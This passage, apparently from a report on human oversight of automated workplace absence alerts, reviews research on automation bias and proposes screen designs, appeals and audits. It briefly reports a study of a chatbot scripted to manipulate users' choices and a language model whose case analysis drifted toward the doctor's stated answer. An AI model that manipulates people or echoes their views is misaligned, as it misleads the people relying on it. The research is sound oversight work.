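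Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately, with 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to request the suggestion, or make their own choice.

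| Design | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but it did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%, because they rejected more good suggestions. This offset most of the gain from rejecting bad ones.

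The balance could be better for absence alerts, because a larger share of them may be wrong. If half the suggestions had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have raised overall accuracy from about 40% to 47%. But people might behave differently with a system that was wrong so often.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which one an employer should choose. A compulsory wait seems poorly suited to absence decisions because a manager can wait 30 seconds without opening the note.

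Buçinca and colleagues also found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, and that those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient, forcing raised success when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mentally demanding work. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Managers who most dislike checking paperwork might therefore benefit least from forcing.

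In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer their choices. Participants who saw no warning followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A short warning, shown when the chatbot tried to manipulate them, reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the warning had no detectable benefit.

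Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Because it measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, it shows that the warning made people disagree more, but not whether they would still have accepted good advice. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

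A box where managers explain why they agree with an alert could fail in the same way. A manager can type "no certificate received" without looking for the certificate. A question is harder to answer without opening the note if the answer appears only there.

### Recording a view before seeing the recommendation

Managers who form their own view before seeing the system's output can compare the two, which should reduce anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing an AI recommendation.

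A trial with doctors found no such advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, asked 70 US doctors to work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The group that gave its own answers before consulting the AI scored 82%, and the group that could use the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that could use the AI from the start did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

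The AI did well on these cases on its own, so the trial offers little evidence about protection from wrong advice. Asking for a person's view first may also cause a problem. The researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently, but its analysis sometimes seemed to follow the doctor's answer. An employer that uses a language model to summarise absence cases should not give it the manager's view until it has written the summary.

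Forming their own opinion first does not prevent every mistake either. In the pathology experiment, experts who had already made their own estimates switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues report that 29 of these switches corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

The question put to a manager about an absence alert needs to be chosen carefully. A manager asked "Do you think this absence is genuine?" can only guess, and the guess may reflect what they already think of the employee. Asking for the last date on the fit note takes a few seconds and gives the manager a fact to compare with the record.

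### Showing the original document

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here for giving people access to the source. In the study, 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

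| What came with the model's answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links to sources improved accuracy whether the model was right or wrong, so they did more than make people disagree with it. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. People who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They also took about twice as long per question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1).

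If managers behave similarly, many will never use a "view certificate" link. An absence system could instead display the fit note at a readable size beside the dates taken from it. Kim and colleagues did not test this layout, but it would remove the step that most of their participants skipped.

Links helped when the model's answer was wrong, but most of that benefit disappeared when the model also gave an explanation. A well-written draft letter beside the fit note might distract managers from the note in a similar way, so the system could hold back the letter until managers have checked the dates.

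Displaying the fit note also exposes the employee's medical condition, which a manager does not need to know to check the dates. The system could hide the condition and still show the clinician's advice. HR would still have to scan paper notes clearly enough for someone to read the handwriting.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants agreed with 82.8% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, compared with 78.2% of wrong answers given alone. Explanations also did not protect people from wrong advice in Cecil and colleagues' hiring experiments.

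Explanations were less persuasive when they contained an obvious contradiction. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

Absence software can hide such contradictions when it turns records into a summary. In the June case, a manager who saw "note covers 28 days from 1 June" next to "cover ended 8 June" would have had good reason to investigate.

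Medical trials give mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

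The model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, which may account for part of the gain. The gain remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the model's accuracy, but it was not statistically significant when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Doctors who saw this list accepted a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of possible reasons for an absence could likewise make the first reason look well considered.

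The results may differ partly because radiologists could check the reasoning against the scan and their own knowledge, while most of Kim and colleagues' participants never looked at a source. But access to evidence is not always enough. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

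*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that people are more likely to check an AI system's output when the benefit seems worth the effort. A useful explanation should therefore make checking easier. For example, "HR typed an eight-day duration on 2 June" gives the manager something specific to check against the note, whereas "The employee has breached the absence policy" only restates the system's conclusion.

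### Showing uncertainty and missing data

An absence system could also show managers which parts of its output are doubtful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people who answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model and then answered again.

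Some participants saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. For others, the researchers highlighted words for which the model's confidence was low, or removed the final answer and left only the reasoning. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | Switched when the advice was right |
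|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Final answer removed | 63% | 58% |

Highlighting and removing the answer both helped people resist bad advice. People also seemed to accept good advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. The reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. None of the three significantly improved the accuracy of final answers, and the reminder's advantage did not appear in the bean task.

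The reminder added little time, but removing the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the bean task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder.

A warning specific to the case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models.

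Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The six cases included both good and bad recommendations, so the higher scores reflect a real gain in accuracy. The trial tested the general figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

The traffic light would work in an absence system only if its rating were based on better evidence than the alert. Three programs that all read the clerk's entry would give the same end date for cover, 8 June. A program that read the fit note could detect the conflict between the note and the entry, though it might also misread the note.

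Showing the system's overall accuracy beside an alert could also lead managers to trust it too much. In the earlier example, the record was correct for about 98% of employees, but half the alerts were wrong. The employer should instead show how often similar alerts have proved wrong, if it has checked enough of them to know.

Missing data is often easier to describe than a probability. A manager can act on "no note linked" or "two unmatched certificates in the HR inbox", but may not know what to do with "73% confidence".

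### Training with the system's own mistakes

People who have had general AI training can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice was wrong in three of six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

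Managers may benefit more from help while they are deciding than from training beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which cognitive forcing at the moment of decision improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching clinicians about biases in advance. In *AI Watchdog*, people who were briefed before using the chatbot tended to report more manipulation, but their compliance did not fall significantly. Managers who have taken a course on automation bias may therefore still approve wrong alerts.

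None of these studies trained people on a system's real mistakes. That approach is promising because managers would learn what their own system's errors look like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible way to reduce automation bias.

An employer could collect 20 old alerts, remove the employees' names, and ask managers to decide each one before seeing the answer. The set might include a note that HR entered with the wrong duration, an issue date treated as the start of cover, and one illness recorded as three. It should also contain correct alerts, so that managers do not learn to reject everything. The employer could count how often managers accept wrong alerts and reject correct ones, before and after training.

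The main drawbacks are the time it takes to establish the right answers and the time managers spend away from other work. Managers who handle only one or two long absences a year may also forget what they learned. A short example shown when an alert appears might suit them better than an annual course.

### Accountability for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

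The fall in omission errors suggests that accountability improved monitoring as well as making people more willing to disagree. People cannot avoid omission errors just by rejecting more advice, because they have to notice the problem themselves.

Kupfer and colleagues found no significant benefit from reminding participants that they were responsible for a hiring decision and would have to explain it. The tasks in the two experiments differed in many ways, so comparing them does not explain this result. But a written reminder is clearly weaker than regular checks by an employer on whether a manager's decisions were accurate.

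For absence alerts, the employer would compare a manager's decisions with the fit notes and count both the wrong flags the manager approved and the correct flags the manager cancelled. Managers who are criticised only for cancelling correct flags have a reason to approve everything, while those criticised only for unfair warnings may reject too many flags.

This takes more work than putting a notice on a screen, because someone has to find out which decisions were right. Managers also need access to the evidence and enough time to review it, or the employer would be holding them responsible for errors they could not have caught.

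### Redesigning one alert

Suppose the June manager's alert reads "Absent without certificate: issue letter". This presents a possible filing error as fact and recommends a punishment before anyone has checked. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises a similar problem in many decision tools, which usually explain only the machine's recommendation and give little help with the alternatives, even when they use cognitive forcing.

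A better screen would first help the manager find out whether the employee had medical cover. It could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Heading | Check medical evidence for absence on 9 June |
| Source of the claim | HR typed the length of cover by hand on 2 June. No one has checked it against the note. |
| Original evidence | The fit note, large enough to read, with the employee's condition hidden |
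| What is unknown | Whether the employee has sent another note, and whether anyone has spoken to them since 1 June |
| Question | "What is the last day this note covers?" followed by an empty date box and the option "I cannot tell" |

The system hides the recorded end date until the manager enters one. In the June case, the manager reads the note and types 28 June. The system then displays the recorded date, 8 June, and flags the conflict. It stops the disciplinary process and sends the record to HR for correction.

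If the manager also enters 8 June, the next screen shows a prompt to telephone the employee, who may have sent another note, but no draft letter yet. If the manager cannot read the note, they can select "I cannot tell" and ask HR or the employee for a clearer copy.

The question gets the manager to form a first view from the evidence, and they cannot answer it by copying the system's date. Some evidence supports asking instead of telling. *AI Watchdog* cites Danry and colleagues (2023), who found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI system framed explanations as questions.

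Rejecting a wrong alert also takes no more work than accepting a correct one, because the manager enters a date in either case. This avoids the extra effort that discouraged corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Different alerts would need different questions. If the software has no linked note, it could show any unmatched certificates and ask the manager to contact the employee. For a "may be fit" note, the manager might have to state which changes the clinician advised and whether the employer can provide them. Too many questions would encourage managers to rush, so each one should be about a fact that could change the decision.

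If this check takes one minute, the employer with 150 alerts a year would spend two and a half hours on it. The earlier estimate was 25 hours because managers needed ten minutes to find and check each note. Most of the saving comes from putting the note on the screen, and a check would still take longer when the note is missing.

The redesign would not catch every error. The clerk and the manager could both misread the same handwriting. If HR attached the note to the wrong employee, the manager would see an empty space and would have to ask for the note. If the clerk typed an end date that was too late, the system might never produce an alert, and the manager would not see the new screen.

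No experiment has tested this exact design. An employer could randomly assign managers to the old or new screen and give both groups the same mixture of correct and wrong alerts, with the employees' details removed. It should measure how many wrong alerts and how many correct ones each group rejects, and how long each decision takes. It should repeat the test after several months, because managers may by then have started to answer without reading the note carefully.

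## Checks, appeals and audits around the manager

A better screen helps only if the manager looks at it. It cannot show a fit note that HR filed under another employee's name, and it does not help a manager who cannot stop the dismissal letter. Employers therefore also need safeguards that work when the first manager misses an error.

### What a line manager needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and aims that suit the role. The researchers reached these conditions by argument, drawing on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, and did not test whether managers who meet them make fewer mistakes.

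A line manager can change the outcome if cancelling an alert stops the process. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to give a person influence. A "dispute" button in an absence system is a pseudo-option if it adds a comment to the file while the software continues towards a hearing.

A manager can judge an attendance alert with imperfect knowledge, but they need the original note, the employee's account and a basic idea of how the software counts absences.

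How well people can control their attention depends partly on the job. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight fails even if the person is willing and well informed. This may happen to a manager who clears absence alerts at the end of a night shift. The employer can set aside time for the task or send each manager fewer alerts.

Conflicting aims are a particular problem for line managers because they have other responsibilities. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring but also invite only the best candidates. A line manager who checks whether an absence flag is fair may also have shifts to fill and an attendance target to meet, and replacing someone who is often ill would help with both. The employer could drop the target, or give the final check to someone who doesn't run the rota.

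Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people who have to file a report after each override may let an output stand if they don't think they can explain their objection well. A manager with a vague suspicion about an alert needs a way to pause it before they can prove it is wrong.

On this account, a person who has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm is morally responsible for preventing it, and several people can share that responsibility. A manager who could neither see the fit note nor stop the letter would bear little of the blame for a wrongful dismissal, and most of it would fall on whoever designed the process.

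### Before any letter goes out

The employer should contact the employee before it takes formal action. Asking "We have no fit note for 9 June. Did you send one?" gives the employee a chance to correct the record, whereas "Explain your unauthorised absence" assumes that the employee broke the rules. A phone call can reveal errors that the file doesn't show, such as a note that HR attached to a colleague's record, and needs that produced no alert, such as a clinician's advice to work shorter shifts.

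Managers should ask every flagged employee the same question, not just the ones they trust. Someone who is ill may not answer, so the employer should try to reach them in more than one way, record each attempt, and treat silence only as missing information.

Next, someone other than the clerk who typed the dates should compare the record with the original note. If there is no note on file, HR should look through its unmatched certificates and ask the employee for a copy.

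During these checks, the software should not send disciplinary letters or cut off the employee's pay, shifts or building access. Designers should settle in advance whether the software waits for an instruction or acts unless a person halts it, a question listed in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). For discipline, waiting is safer because if the manager is on holiday, the case is delayed and the employee is not dismissed automatically.

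The pause must apply to every connected program. Ibrahim Diallo's managers wanted to keep him, but they could not stop the instructions that cancelled his access. Each pause also needs a named person in charge and a review date. Otherwise, an employee who really has stopped coming to work could stay on the rota for weeks while colleagues cover the shifts. An employer might need to remove access immediately if it suspects theft, but not because a fit note is missing.

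### Appeals that start from the evidence

In the June timeline, the appeal manager first read the printout and the dismissal letter, which both repeated the clerk's mistake. An employer can instead have the reviewer read the fit note, hear from the employee and write down which dates the note covers before seeing the attendance record and the first manager's decision.

In a similar arrangement, people see a system's output after making up their own minds. Sterz and colleagues mention this as a possible way to reduce anchoring. The evidence is mixed, and the trial with 70 doctors found no significant benefit. But in an absence case, showing the output second also makes it hard to skip the note.

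The reviewer needs the authority to reinstate the employee and correct the data. In the June case, changing the end of cover from 8 to 28 June would be only the start. HR would also have to:

- replace the "unauthorised" code and recalculate any absence score
- withdraw the hearing invitation and the dismissal letter
- restore pay, shifts and access
- correct the data in payroll and in any tool that predicts absence
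- review later decisions that relied on the mistake

If HR misses one of these, the employee's next cold could set off another alert based on the old error. Someone should recheck the record a few days later, in case a transfer from another program has restored the wrong date.

A right to challenge a decision may matter more to employees than an assurance that someone reviewed it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people considered a process fairer if they could contest the decision, but which found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. The study measured perceptions, so it does not show which arrangement corrects more errors.

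### How much a second reviewer adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act normally requires at least two competent people to verify a biometric identification by a high-risk system separately before an organisation acts on it, according to the text in Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* The Article does not require this for decisions about absence, but an employer could choose to do so.

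How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the first. In this invented example, 100 wrong flags reach a manager who catches 40% of them:

| Arrangement | Wrong flags that remain |
|---|---|
| The manager alone | 60 |
| A second reviewer who independently catches 40% | 36 |
| A second reviewer who copies the manager | 60 |
| A second reviewer who works separately but finds the same cases difficult | 45 |
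| A second reviewer who sees only the cases that employees appeal | 54 |
| One reviewer who reads the original note and catches 90% | 10 |

The manager leaves 60 wrong flags in place. An independent second reviewer catches 40% of those, or 24, leaving 36, but a reviewer who copies the manager's conclusion catches none.

Two reviewers who work in separate rooms are not necessarily independent, because both may find the same errors hard to spot. Suppose that 50 of 100 errors are easy to spot and each reviewer catches 70% of them, while the other 50 involve illegible handwriting and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer catches 40% overall, but together they miss 50 × 0.3² + 50 × 0.9² = 45 errors, compared with 100 × 0.6² = 36 if they were independent.

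An appeals process helps even less if few people use it. If a quarter of the 60 employees appeal, the reviewer sees 15 cases and corrects six of them, while the other 45 employees get no second check.

Under these assumptions, one reviewer who reads the note does far better than two who don't. Adding a second reviewer can also mean that more correct flags are cancelled. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct flags, and either can cancel a flag alone, together they will cancel 19% of them.

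### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Adding reviewers can also make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents. He found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance and let governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or reject.

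Green also argues that human oversight shifts the blame. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement, then point to the human reviewer when someone criticises the algorithm. Austria's public employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that informed decisions about help for jobseekers. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as just a "second opinion".

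In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed poor detective work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the officers who used it.

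After a wrongful dismissal, an employer could likewise discipline the manager who didn't open the fit note, and leave in place the software that split one illness into three and the workload that gave the manager seconds for each alert. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice make an independent judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has also warned in a briefing on human oversight that adding a person should not be a way to avoid accountability (EDPS, 2025).

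Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. He adds that even perfect oversight cannot make an unjust system just, and that applies to an attendance rule that penalises disabled staff.

The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught automated errors. The Danish recruiters whom Kaya and Bogers studied chose more gender-balanced groups of candidates than the AI system suggested. However, they were adding candidates to a list, not catching a mistake in a record.

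Whether human review helps also depends on the task. *Humanwashing*, which largely shares Green's view, cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But they did better together when the AI alone did not outperform people, and worse when it did. If that pattern holds here, human review is more likely to improve the dates in an absence record than to improve an accurate prediction of how long someone will be ill.

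*The Human Oversight Fallacy* takes a middle position, arguing that current ideas about oversight make unrealistic assumptions about human judgement but that oversight is still a necessary safeguard. Green doesn't propose letting algorithms run alone either. The disagreement is over whether the promise of human review can justify using a system before anyone has shown that the review works.

In absence management, Green's argument is strongest when an employer knows its records are poor. If two thirds of its "no certificate" flags are wrong, it should fix how it receives notes before asking managers to catch the errors one at a time. His demand for evidence applies even to a good system, because an employer that relies on managers' checks should find out what those checks catch.

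### Why override rates mislead

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of UK organisations using AI reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how many errors the checks find.

The override rate, the share of flags that managers cancel, is the easiest measure to collect, but it doesn't show how many wrong flags they miss. A manager who cancels five flags out of 100 has a 5% override rate whether those five were the only wrong ones or 50 were wrong and the manager missed at least 45.

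Some regulators have treated very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is making a real decision. Such agreement is a good reason to investigate, but setting a target for overrides would be a mistake. Green cites several studies in which people's overrides made decisions worse. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

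*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight: correcting single outputs as they appear, looking for patterns across many cases so that someone can change the system, and enforcing legal duties. A line manager can do only the first. If 30 managers each correct a record that split one illness into separate absences, and nobody compares the cases, the faulty rule will stay in the software.

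### Testing with known errors

An employer can measure deference by giving managers cases whose answers it already knows. Langer and colleagues contrast such tests with checklists, on which an auditor can tick "the reviewer has been told about automation bias" without learning whether the reviewer catches any errors. Tests show whether the reviewer catches errors, but they take more time and expertise, and the employer may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. The researchers suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

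HR could test how managers handle absence alerts by mixing files for fictional employees into their normal work. Some files would contain a valid note and a wrong flag, and others a correct flag. The software must block any real letters or pay changes, and someone in HR must be ready to answer if the manager phones the "employee". Managers should know that the employer runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

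The employer should count both wrong approvals and wrong cancellations, and include some similar files with no alert. If managers misread the note just as often without an alert, the problem is probably the handwriting or their training, not deference to the alert.

Medical researchers have separated these causes in a similar way. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help to automation bias, so more than half had some other cause.

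A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. Suppose a manager faces 30 wrong flags and catches them all. If p is the manager's true miss rate, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

The manager could therefore still miss nearly one wrong flag in ten. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is 10% here. With only five tests and no misses, the exact limit is about 45%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss.

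Few line managers will see that many cases. An employer can combine results from many managers to estimate how well its process works, but the average could hide one manager who approves everything. The calculation also assumes that the test errors resemble real ones. For example, a test with thirty wrong end dates doesn't measure whether managers notice a missing "may be fit" recommendation.

### Time spent and appeals upheld

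Software logs can show how long a manager spent on each case and whether they opened the note. A few seconds is too short to read a note, but a manager who had the case open for ten minutes could have been doing something else. Times are therefore most useful for choosing which decisions to re-examine. If the employer sets targets for these times, managers can meet them by leaving the screen open for longer.

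Suppose an employer issues 200 warnings in a year, ten employees appeal and five succeed. The employer could report that half of appeals succeeded, or that it reversed only 2.5% of its warnings. Neither figure shows how many of the 190 warnings that were not appealed were wrong.

To find out, the employer could compare a random sample of 40 of those 190 with the original evidence. If four were wrong, that would suggest roughly 19 wrong warnings among the employees who never appealed, nearly four times as many as the appeals uncovered. With a sample of 40, the true number could be well above or below 19, but the check would include people who were too ill or discouraged to complain.

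If few appeals succeed, the first decisions may have been sound, or appeal managers may have copied them. Sending appeal managers a few test cases would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Differences by disability

Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities. An employer should make a similar comparison for disability, but override rates alone could hide a serious difference. In this invented example, managers cancel the same share of flags in both groups:

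| | Disabled employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong flags | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong flags that managers cancel | 20 | 20 |
| Correct flags that managers cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong flags that remain | 30 | 5 |

Managers override 20% of flags for both disabled employees and other employees. But they catch only 40% of the wrong flags against disabled employees, compared with 80% of those against other employees, and disabled employees are left with six times as many uncorrected errors. Disabled employees might receive more wrong flags because some of them have longer illnesses and send more notes.

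Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidance, a group's selection rate is a concern if it is below 80% of another group's. Kaya and Bogers caution that this rule may not suit other countries. Here the catch rate for disabled employees is half that for other employees, so whichever rule of thumb the employer uses, it should investigate.

The numbers in an audit will often be small, and some disabled employees will not have told their employer about their condition. A small employer may learn more by reading each case closely than by comparing percentages. It should also limit who sees the data, because a table with two or three disabled employees could identify them.

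### Involving staff in the design

Private companies have no exact equivalent of the public approval Green proposes, but they could easily adapt his example. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report in public and then approves or rejects the technology. Before switching on an absence system, an employer could give staff and their unions a similar report, covering the evidence behind the system, its known errors and who can stop it, and answer their objections.

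Managers can help design the review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combined workshops on oversight work with research on what makes jobs motivating. It extended Sterz and colleagues' four conditions into advice for interface designers. It suggests that people who identify with the oversight role see their contribution as meaningful. Satisfying work may also make them more likely to have suitable aims, though it cannot guarantee this.

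Employees whose absences the software records know about different problems. Someone with a long illness may know that the app rejects hospital forms, or that each new note opens a new absence. *Humanwashing* observes that people rarely describe those affected by a decision as being "in the loop". Before launch, an employer could ask several employees with recent long absences to submit sample notes, then compare the notes with the records the system creates.
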